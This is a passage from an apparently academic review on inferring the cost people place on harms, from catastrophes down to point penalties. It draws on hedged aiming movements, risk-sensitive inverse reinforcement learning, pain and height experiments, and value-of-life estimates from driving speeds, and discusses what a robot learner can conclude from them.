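The grid works because the player can't rule out a slip. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved a more general result for choices between two options. In one of their examples, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor has to weigh the two possible mistakes only if the tests leave some doubt. Without doubt, every sensible doctor makes the same decision, so an observer learns nothing about how the doctor weighs them.

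If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least 1 in 20, or 5%. An observer who sees the doctor treat patients at 6% but not at 4% can infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack between about 16 and 24 times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − η of being right, Laidlaw and Russell show that the following number of decisions is enough:

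number of decisions = ln(2/η) / (p × ε)

Here p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all probabilities of a heart attack are equally common, p is 1, and about 370 decisions are enough to estimate the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, ten times as many decisions are needed. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can do much better. If no cases are uncertain, no number of decisions is enough to estimate the threshold.

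The same holds for aiming. Someone whose movements scatter with a σ of 1 mm should shift their aim by 0.10 mm if L is 5 and by 0.26 mm if L is 100. That difference is hard to measure, even with so little scatter. After 40 movements, the estimate of 1 + L could be off by a factor of about 265 in either direction, compared with a factor of four for someone with a σ of 4 mm. A robot can therefore learn more about a penalty from a clumsy person than from a skilled one, as long as both aim optimally.

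People often don't make the best use of all the information available, and Laidlaw and Russell allow for one kind of error. A hurried doctor, for example, might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best use of those two measurements. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, inferring the doctor's decision threshold takes about as many decisions as it would if the doctor used everything. If the observer must also infer which information the doctor uses, the threshold can still be recovered under some technical conditions, but doubling the precision can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

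They could not allow for every kind of error. If the observer knows only that a person's expected loss is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited data will not determine the threshold. This is the flat-peak problem again, and it is more serious for aiming than their positive results might suggest. Those results apply to people who choose the best rule from a restricted set, but someone aiming near a penalty may move away from it only until their winnings are good enough.

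Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the person and the observer both know the true probabilities, which for aiming means that the believed noise equals σ. They assume that people minimise expected loss, and leave distorted probabilities and other attitudes to risk for later work.

### Inferring risk attitude and cost together

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, dropped that last assumption. In their model, a person has a set of probabilities in mind for what might happen, and judges each action by the worst expected cost over that set:

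perceived cost = the highest value of Σ (probability × cost) for any probabilities in the set

A person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and prepares for the worst case if it contains all possible probabilities. Sets in between can describe people who exaggerate one danger, or who are unsure how likely it is. People seem to dislike being unsure of the probabilities. When they can win money by drawing a red ball, most prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer it when black wins instead.

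The model also avoids one of the problems with the variance formula discussed earlier. Under the model, doubling every cost doubles the perceived cost, so a mild dislike of risk doesn't become extreme when the stakes rise.

It can be hard for an observer to separate the probabilities from the costs. A driver who thinks the car in front is twice as likely to brake as it really is will keep the same distance as one who thinks a collision is twice as bad. Only the second driver will also be more careful when a collision could happen in another way, such as when the car in front changes lanes. Singh and colleagues first estimate the products of probabilities and costs, then try to split them, and they warn that the split can fail. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated cost weights clustered near the true ones.

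Ten people then played a driving game with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car kept going as before, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes, with a probability of 10%. The players knew about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for about a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

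The researchers fitted a risk-neutral model and the risk-sensitive model to each player. Cost in both models was a weighted sum of six features, including getting too close, falling too far behind and changing acceleration abruptly. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten players, by 3% to 22% and by 11% on average.

The largest improvement over the risk-neutral model was for a player who stayed about six car lengths behind. The model represented this player as believing that the chance of braking was between about 50% and 85%, when it was really 30%. The model's predictions were worst when the cars were far apart, and much better than the risk-neutral model's when the cars were close enough to collide. For another player, who drove about three car lengths behind, the two models performed about equally well.

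These are improvements in prediction. The inferred penalties could not be checked, because nobody knew how much the players wanted to avoid a collision. The fitted weights suggest that the estimated penalty depends heavily on the model. The ratio of the weight on getting too close to the weight on falling too far behind is roughly comparable to a penalty ratio. For the player six car lengths behind, this ratio was about twice as high in the risk-sensitive model as in the risk-neutral one, but for another cautious player it was about one-seventh as high. One might have expected it to fall for both, since in the risk-sensitive model some of their caution can come from how they view the probabilities.

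Singh and colleagues use the same weights to argue that changing the costs alone can't explain how people handle risk, which is a good reason to model risk attitude. But an observer who wants to know how much a person fears a collision would get very different answers from the same minute of driving, depending on the model.

Their model also treats the leading car as the source of danger and gives every player the same reaction time. But a player who knows they are slow or clumsy with the pedals should leave a larger gap. Under the model, that gap would have to come from the player's costs or their view of the leading car. An observer who assumes the wrong σ makes a similar mistake when interpreting where someone aims.

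### Choosing informative situations

A robot can create revealing situations instead of waiting for them, because its actions affect what people have to respond to. In the heart-attack example, an observer who could choose the cases would start with a patient whose risk was 50%, then move to 25% or 75% depending on the doctor's decision, and keep halving the range. Six decisions would find the threshold to within one percentage point, instead of about 370. This assumes the doctor always switches at the same probability. Choosing the cases also usually means describing hypothetical patients, and Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may judge described risks differently from those they have experienced.

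*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the model that Singh and colleagues used. Each action a person takes can rule out some of the sets of probabilities they might have in mind, but many actions rule out nothing new. The method predicts how the person might respond to each manoeuvre and favours manoeuvres whose responses are likely to rule out more sets. In tests on six simulated experts, with 30 runs for each, it learned faster than choosing manoeuvres at random, and its results varied less between runs.

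The test with human drivers was much weaker. The leading car followed fixed probabilities, and Chen, Wang and colleagues checked afterwards whether their method would have chosen the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. In one episode, a driver kept up a high speed for about four seconds while closing in on the car ahead, which suggested that the driver thought it was unlikely to brake. At that point, the method would have chosen acceleration with a probability of 42%, only slightly more than the 38% for keeping a steady speed. The researchers did not run the drivers through both versions because people tend to change their driving style between sessions to do better. This is also a problem for the method, which assumes that a person's view of the risks stays fixed.

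To learn more about a person's costs in an aiming task, a robot could narrow the target or add known noise. Outside a simulator, though, the most informative situations are often the ones closest to an accident, so a robot that created them would risk causing the harm it is learning to avoid.

### Constraints and reward distributions

Several recent methods learn what people avoid without estimating how bad it is. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how they work. The learner is given the task's reward, and the method assumes that the expert maximises it without breaking some unknown rule. The learner trains a policy to collect the reward, finds the states that this policy visits and the expert avoids, and treats them as forbidden. It then retrains the policy under the new rule and repeats the process.

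Rules of this kind allow the learner to break them only as often as the expert does, a limit that may not suit a robot with different motor noise. A person with a σ of 4 mm who aims optimally for an L of 5 hits the penalty region about once in 250 movements. To match that rate, a robot with a σ of 8 mm would have to shift its aim by 12 mm, well outside the 18 mm strip, and would earn 32 points a movement when it could earn 46. A robot with a σ of 1 mm could aim much closer to the penalty region than it needs to and still meet the limit.

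Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which gives each action a single value combining its expected reward with an assessment of how safe it is. A policy can therefore accept some risk for a large enough reward, instead of treating every action as either safe or forbidden. They tested the method on benchmark tasks, and it still needs to observe the task reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises constraint learning for needing this kind of separation between task and safety, and instead learns from preferences that mix several unknown objectives. The separation is easy on a touch screen, where the experimenter sets the points, but an observer at a dinner table would first have to know how much someone wanted to save the wine.

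Other researchers have kept the rewards but treated them as uncertain. A robot that grips a fragile object the same way twice may break it only once, so the reward for the same action varies. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the whole distribution of rewards from recorded behaviour. Most earlier methods match only averages, so they can't distinguish an action that always brings a penalty of 1 from one that brings a penalty of 100 one time in a hundred. The new method compares the full range of outcomes for the expert and the learner, and looks for rewards under which the expert does at least as well as the learner at every point in that range.

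This is useful when accidents are rare, but it doesn't determine the person's risk attitude. In their main experiments, Wu, Zhao and Wu fixed that attitude in advance, judging each policy by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. If a person were less cautious than that, the method would have to explain the difference some other way, most likely through the rewards. They tested the method on simulated problems, data on animal behaviour and brain activity, and simulated robots, but not on people avoiding a penalty.

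### Costs from real hedging

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to human arm movements. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both infer cost weights that change during a reach. The later paper found that smooth acceleration and effort mattered at some stages and precision mattered more at the end. Such weights could help a robot move like a person or predict where a hand is going. The weights describe the cost of the movement itself, and neither paper infers the penalty for an error to one side.

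An experiment with a hockey puck seems to be the closest anyone has come. In *People use Newtonian physics in intuitive sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Tatai, Straub and Rothkopf (2023) had nine students slide a real puck along a table in virtual reality. A green area 20 cm deep earned them 1 point, and a red area of the same size just behind it lost them 1, 3 or 5 points. The target was 0.5, 1.15 or 1.8 metres away. Each person made 720 scored slides over two days, some of them without a red area.

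People aimed shorter when there was a penalty, and shorter still when it was larger. The researchers compared models of how they chose their aim. One model included the physics of sliding, in which the distance grows with the square of the puck's speed and so becomes more variable for far targets. Another assumed the same scatter at every distance. The researchers also fitted a version of each model in which every person had their own exponent b for losses:

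felt loss = (points lost)^b

Someone with a b of 0.5 would treat a loss of 5 points as a loss of about 2.2, and someone with a b of 1.5 would treat it as a loss of about 11. Allowing for these personal losses improved the predictions of both models. Including the physics improved them more, so a robot might gain more from a good model of human noise than from a detailed model of human preferences. The formula can't describe someone who counts every loss double, because a loss of 1 point stays at 1 whatever b is.

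The personal costs inferred from real hedging differ from the announced costs, and the size of the penalty affected people's aim less than it should have. Averaged over people and distances, the penalties of 1, 3 and 5 points shortened the slides by about 4, 5 and 7 cm. An observer who used the penalty of 1 for calibration and inferred the other two from the strip formula would get about 1.4 instead of 3, and about 2.4 instead of 5. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes that the scatter of the slides is constant, but it grew with distance. Still, the inferred penalties are too low, as in many of the aiming experiments.

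No robot was involved, and the researchers knew every penalty. Straub and colleagues inferred asymmetric losses from throws and other movements without an announced penalty, but had no true values to compare them with. Hanslope and Aitchison had a true value that their learner didn't know, but their player chose a level of care instead of hedging a movement. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a robot learner can recover the true value of a hidden penalty from real hedged movements.

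Such a test could use existing data from Wolf and colleagues, who recorded 72,000 eye movements toward a bar on which the penalty was twice the reward. A learner given the endpoints and the layout, but not the penalty, should return a penalty-to-reward ratio of 2. It might return a ratio closer to 1, however, because equal rewards and penalties better fitted the aims of the participants who performed best.

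## Estimating the cost of a catastrophe

In the aiming experiments, people lost only points or a little money when they hit the penalty region, so they could hit it many times in a session. An injury or a death may happen once or never. To estimate the loss a person assigns to such an event, an observer has to rely on errors so large that movements rarely produce them. People may also respond to the danger by slowing down or refusing to move, instead of shifting their aim.

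### The far tail of the noise

The strip formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve however large they are. If a penalty is a million times as bad as the reward is good, the best aim on the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm is 12.3 mm from the centre, and a person aiming there would hit the penalty about once in 19 million movements. Nobody will record enough movements to check that figure, and the person can't have learned it from experience either.

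The errors might instead follow a Laplace distribution, which can have the same σ but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With a σ of 4 mm, the chance of overshooting by more than a given distance falls by 30% for each extra millimetre. Under a bell curve, it falls by 57% between 12 and 13 mm and by 73% between 20 and 21 mm. As long as the best aim is inside the target, the best shift for Laplace noise is:

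δ = σ × ln(1 + L) / √8

The table shows what happens if an observer assumes a bell curve when the person's noise is really Laplace.

| True L | Best shift, bell curve | Best shift, Laplace noise | L inferred from the Laplace shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 mm | 2.5 mm | 16 |
| 100 | 4.1 mm | 6.5 mm | about 1,500 |
| 500 | 5.5 mm | 8.8 mm | about 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 mm | none: better not to move | none |

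The last row differs because of what happens beyond the far edge of the target. With Laplace noise, moving the aim another millimetre past that edge cuts the chances of hitting the target and the penalty by the same 30%, so the person can never get more than about 580 hits on the target for each hit on the penalty. If L is above 580, every aim loses on average and the best choice is to stay still. An observer can then infer that L is more than 580, but can't distinguish a broken arm from a death. With a bell curve, some aim always gains on average. Even when L is a million and the reward is 100 points, the best aim earns an average of 15 points.

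Laplace noise is an extreme example. A few hundred endpoints would usually rule it out, and the endpoints Zhang and colleagues recorded were close to normally distributed. Occasional slips are much harder to rule out. Suppose 99% of a person's movements have a σ of 4 mm and the other 1% have a σ of 12 mm. More than half of all sessions of 300 movements would contain no endpoint more than 16 mm from the aim point, so the slips would usually go unnoticed. Yet once L exceeded about 750, the person would lose on average by aiming anywhere on or near the target.

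The person's aim depends on how likely they believe large errors are, and on any tendency to underweight small probabilities. Someone who has never slipped may not allow for slips at all.

### Slowing down, using a guard and refusing

People facing serious harm can do more than shift their aim. If they slow down, they give up time for a lower risk, and someone who chooses the best speed slows down until further delay would cost as much as the risk it removes. At that point:

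cost of the harm = value of the extra time / reduction in the chance of harm

For example, if someone spends an extra second, worth 1 cent to them, to lower the chance of a bad cut by 1 in 10,000, they are acting as if the cut would cost about $100. To use this formula, the observer has to know what the person's time is worth and how the risk changes with speed.

A person's choice of whether to use a tool or a guard gives only a bound on how large they think the penalty is. Suppose using a guard takes away 1% of the reward each time and removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of the penalty. Someone who uses it must think the penalty is at least about 20 times the reward, and someone who doesn't must think it is at most that. In *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter (2006) points out that nearly everyone adopts cheap, effective safety devices and hardly anyone adopts expensive, ineffective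 ones, so a typical person's choice doesn't narrow the range much.

The route a person takes to avoid pain also puts bounds on how much effort avoiding it is worth to them. *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge* (2022) describes a task in which the shortest arm movement carried an 80% chance of a painful stimulus, a longer one carried a 40% chance and the longest carried none. Choosing the middle route gives both an upper and a lower limit, while choosing the longest gives only a lower limit.

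Refusing to act also gives a lower limit, but it leaves no endpoint to analyse, so an observer can easily overlook it. Suppose five people have an L of 100, five have an L of 1,000, and all ten have Laplace noise. The second five, who fear the accident more, won't move. An observer who analyses only the recorded movements, even with the correct noise distribution, will conclude that everyone has an L of 100.

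Ashenfelter describes the same problem for people who accept a risk of death in return for money or time. Their acceptance puts an upper limit on the cost they attach to the risk, because the offer was worth at least that much to them. The remedy he describes is to treat refusals as missing data and model the decision to accept together with the value of the offer. This requires an assumption about how the unobserved influences on the two are distributed, and he warns that it demands a lot of the data. An observer of movements should at least count the refusals and record each one as a lower limit on L.

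### Experiments with pain and height

Kühn, Bagnato and colleagues (2021), in *Arm movement adaptation to concurrent pain constraints*, used real pain. They strapped each of 23 men by the hand to a slider beneath a sprung metal sheet. Half a second after a warning tone, the sheet slapped the man's hand unless he had pulled it back. On most trials, there was a panel behind his elbow. Touching the panel was harmless for 11 of the men but gave the other 12 an electric shock, which the researchers had adjusted to feel as painful as the slap.

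When the panel was close, the men in the harmless group hit only the panel on 11 of 44 trials and got only the slap on one. The men in the shock group hit only the panel on 6 of 72 trials and got only the slap on 11. They hedged against real pain by accepting more slaps to avoid shocks. Only the shock group moved more slowly when there was a panel behind them. The numbers are small, though, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how far or how fast they pulled back.

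In another condition, the men knew there was a 50% chance of a panel. They moved much as they did when the panel was certain to be there, and Kühn and colleagues conclude that people plan for the worst case. This is weak evidence, because someone who weighed the probabilities correctly might also have changed their movements very little. On the 18 mm strip, halving an L of 100 reduces the best shift by only 0.6 mm. Kühn and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people reached more slowly as the chance of touching a painful object rose. That is better evidence that caution increases with expected harm, although the experimenters varied the chance of pain, not its severity.

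Height can also create a real threat. Adkin, Frank and colleagues (2000) had 62 adults stand for two minutes on surfaces 40, 100 and 160 cm above the ground. According to O'Brien and Ahmed, people controlled their posture more tightly the higher they stood, and the changes were larger when the heights went up than when they came down. Caution at a given height therefore depends partly on what the person has just experienced.

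People standing at the edge of a platform also lean away from it, which is probably the closest real-world equivalent to an aim shift. *Selective preservation of changes to standing balance control* (2021) found that this lean barely faded with repeated exposure, even in people whose anxiety did. But when the threat is an unpredictable push forward or backward, people are similarly anxious yet lean forward and sway more, so an observer has to know what someone is afraid of before interpreting how they stand.

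Danger can also change the noise. In O'Brien and Ahmed's experiment, people's endpoints scattered less on the platform than on the ground, in both reaching and leaning. Practice may explain some of this, since everyone started on the ground. But in leaning, scatter also fell most for the people whose skin conductance (a measure of arousal) rose most. If people know they are steadier at height, an observer who uses their σ from the ground will underestimate the penalty, as with someone who has slowed down.

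Standing on the platform did not make participants choose the riskier target less often. When they leaned, the more aroused they became, the more their choices shifted toward risk. However, the targets paid money and missing one did not make anyone fall, so these choices don't show how people would aim if a miss caused an injury.

These experiments suggest that people become more careful when the harm is real, but they don't show that shifts in aim grow with the logarithm of the harm's cost. Testing that would require several harms with a known cost to each person. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* (2024) calls for more work on tasks with actual physical consequences, and *Reaching accuracy declines with postural demand during whole-body leaning* (2026) reports that it "remains poorly understood" how the nervous system estimates and accepts the risk of falling.

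### The value of a life from driving speed

Economists have long used the risks people accept to estimate the cost of a death. The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people would trade for a small change in the chance of dying, divided by that change. If someone would accept no less than $500 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $5 million.

Drivers make a trade of this kind when they choose a speed. Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983), in *The Optimum Speed Limit*, assume that a driver speeds up until going 1 mph faster is no longer worthwhile. At that speed, for each mile driven:

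value of a life = (value of the time saved − cost of the extra fuel) / extra chance of death

The researchers took 85 mph, roughly the speed on the German autobahn, as the speed people would choose without a limit. They estimated that going 1 mph faster at that speed saves half a second per mile and adds about 4.5 deaths per 10 billion miles. The implied value of a life is $172,919 if an hour of driving time is worth $10, $1.7 million at $15, and $3.3 million at $20. Doubling the value of time from $10 to $20 multiplies the implied value of a life by 19 because the extra fuel costs about $9.40 per hour saved, which leaves only about 60 cents to offset the risk when an hour is worth $10. The researchers offered these figures as illustrations.

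Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), studied the choices of American states. In 1987, the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 of the 47 states with such roads did so. In the 21 of these with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Valued at the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million per life in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. This is an upper limit on the value these states placed on a life, because they accepted the trade. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also modelled why some states refused, to estimate the value itself. These estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

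The estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model. Ashenfelter's 2006 estimates from the same change in the law range from $1.1 million to $8.9 million. For rural interstates alone, the estimate is $1.6 million if the model uses proportional changes in travel time and deaths, and $5.9 million if it uses absolute changes.

Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, counted the injuries, fuel use, pollution and harm to other people caused by faster driving, as well as the deaths. He found that driving faster was worthwhile for the driver if a life was worth $6.0 million or less, but worthwhile for society only if it was worth no more than $0.9 million to $2.0 million. If a person is also avoiding other harms, an observer who attributes all of their caution to one possible accident will overestimate the cost of that accident.

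Drivers may also be wrong about the risk. Svenson, in *Driving speed changes and subjective estimates of time savings, accident risks and braking* (2009), found that people underestimated how much the risk of an injury rises with speed and grossly underestimated how much the risk of a death rises. Peer, in *Speeding and the time-saving bias* (2010), describes a tendency to overestimate the time saved by speeding up when already driving fast. Both errors encourage people to drive faster than they would if they knew the facts, so their speed makes them seem to value their lives less than they do. Suppose a driver values time at $15 an hour and chooses 85 mph, but believes that extra speed saves one and a half times as much time as it really does and adds half as much risk. This driver values their life at about $8 million, but Jondrow and colleagues' method would give $1.7 million.

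Jondrow and colleagues accept that their method fails if drivers are poorly informed, but argue that drivers learn about their own risk from close calls. Ashenfelter replies that mistaken beliefs would not be a problem if researchers knew what they were, though finding out may be very difficult. He considers state governments better informed than most people who take risks. Comparing roads can also mislead researchers because people drive faster where it is safer, so speed and deaths can look unrelated even though driving faster causes deaths. Using a change in the law avoids this problem. A robot that watched people move quickly around harmless objects and slowly around dangerous ones could likewise wrongly conclude that speed was safe.

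Driving estimates have a large advantage over estimates from aim because governments count road deaths over hundreds of billions of miles. Researchers can calculate the chance of a fatal crash from these counts instead of guessing it from the shape of a bell curve. An error in that risk changes the inferred value roughly in proportion, whereas an error in σ on the strip raises 1 + L to a power. A robot watching someone use a kitchen knife would rarely have such accident records.

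### When a tenfold error matters

Even a rough estimate of the cost of a catastrophe, inferred from aim, may be enough for a robot that only has to choose its own aim. On the 18 mm strip, a tenfold error in L moves the robot's aim by only about 2 mm if its σ is 4 mm, and by 0.13 mm if its σ is 1 mm.

Whether 2 mm matters depends on how severe the penalty is. The table shows the average winnings of the robot with a σ of 4 mm when the reward is 100 points, assuming its noise follows a bell curve.

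| True L | L ten times too low | L correct | L ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 points | 84 points | 75 points |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 49 points | 37 points |

When L is 100, the robot still does fairly well with either error. When L is 10,000, underestimating it tenfold wipes out the winnings, while overestimating it loses about a quarter of them. The robot's own loss from misjudging L is therefore asymmetric, so it should lean toward higher estimates.

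The reply to the pessimist fails when the robot has to decide whether to act. Suppose a task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that no change of aim can reduce. The robot should do the task only if L is below about 10,000. If L is really 30,000 and the robot estimates 3,000, it will go ahead and lose about twice the reward on average each time. The expected loss from an accident is proportional to L, so no logarithm shrinks the error in the estimate. An estimate that is accurate enough for deciding where to put a knife down can therefore be too inaccurate for deciding whether to pick it up near a child.

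### Reporting the estimate

When a person has shifted their aim, the observer can report an interval for L, but it should account for uncertainty about the shape of the noise as well as sampling error. A shift of 6.5 mm on the 18 mm strip implies an L of 100 if the noise is Laplace and about 1,500 if it follows a bell curve. If the observer averaged 40 movements and knew σ exactly, an interval covering both noise shapes would run from about 40 to about 6,000. A robot with a σ of 4 mm and bell-curve noise would shift its own aim by 3.3 mm at the lower end of that interval and 7.7 mm at the upper end. The upper end would be safer for deciding whether to act.

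If the person refused to move, or chose the highest level of care available, as Hanslope and Aitchison's players could near the cliff, the observer should report a lower bound. Reporting "580 times the reward" instead of "at least 580 times the reward" would make the most feared outcomes look moderate. The bound also depends on the assumed noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, someone who cared only about average winnings would never refuse to move, so a refusal would be a sign that the model was wrong.

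Ranking outcomes by one person's shifts requires fewer assumptions, because a larger shift indicates a worse outcome whether the noise follows a bell curve or a Laplace distribution. The observer still has to check that the person did not slow down or become steadier for the more frightening outcome, because either change could reverse the ranking. A robot also cannot determine from a ranking whether the worst outcome is bad enough to justify not doing the task.
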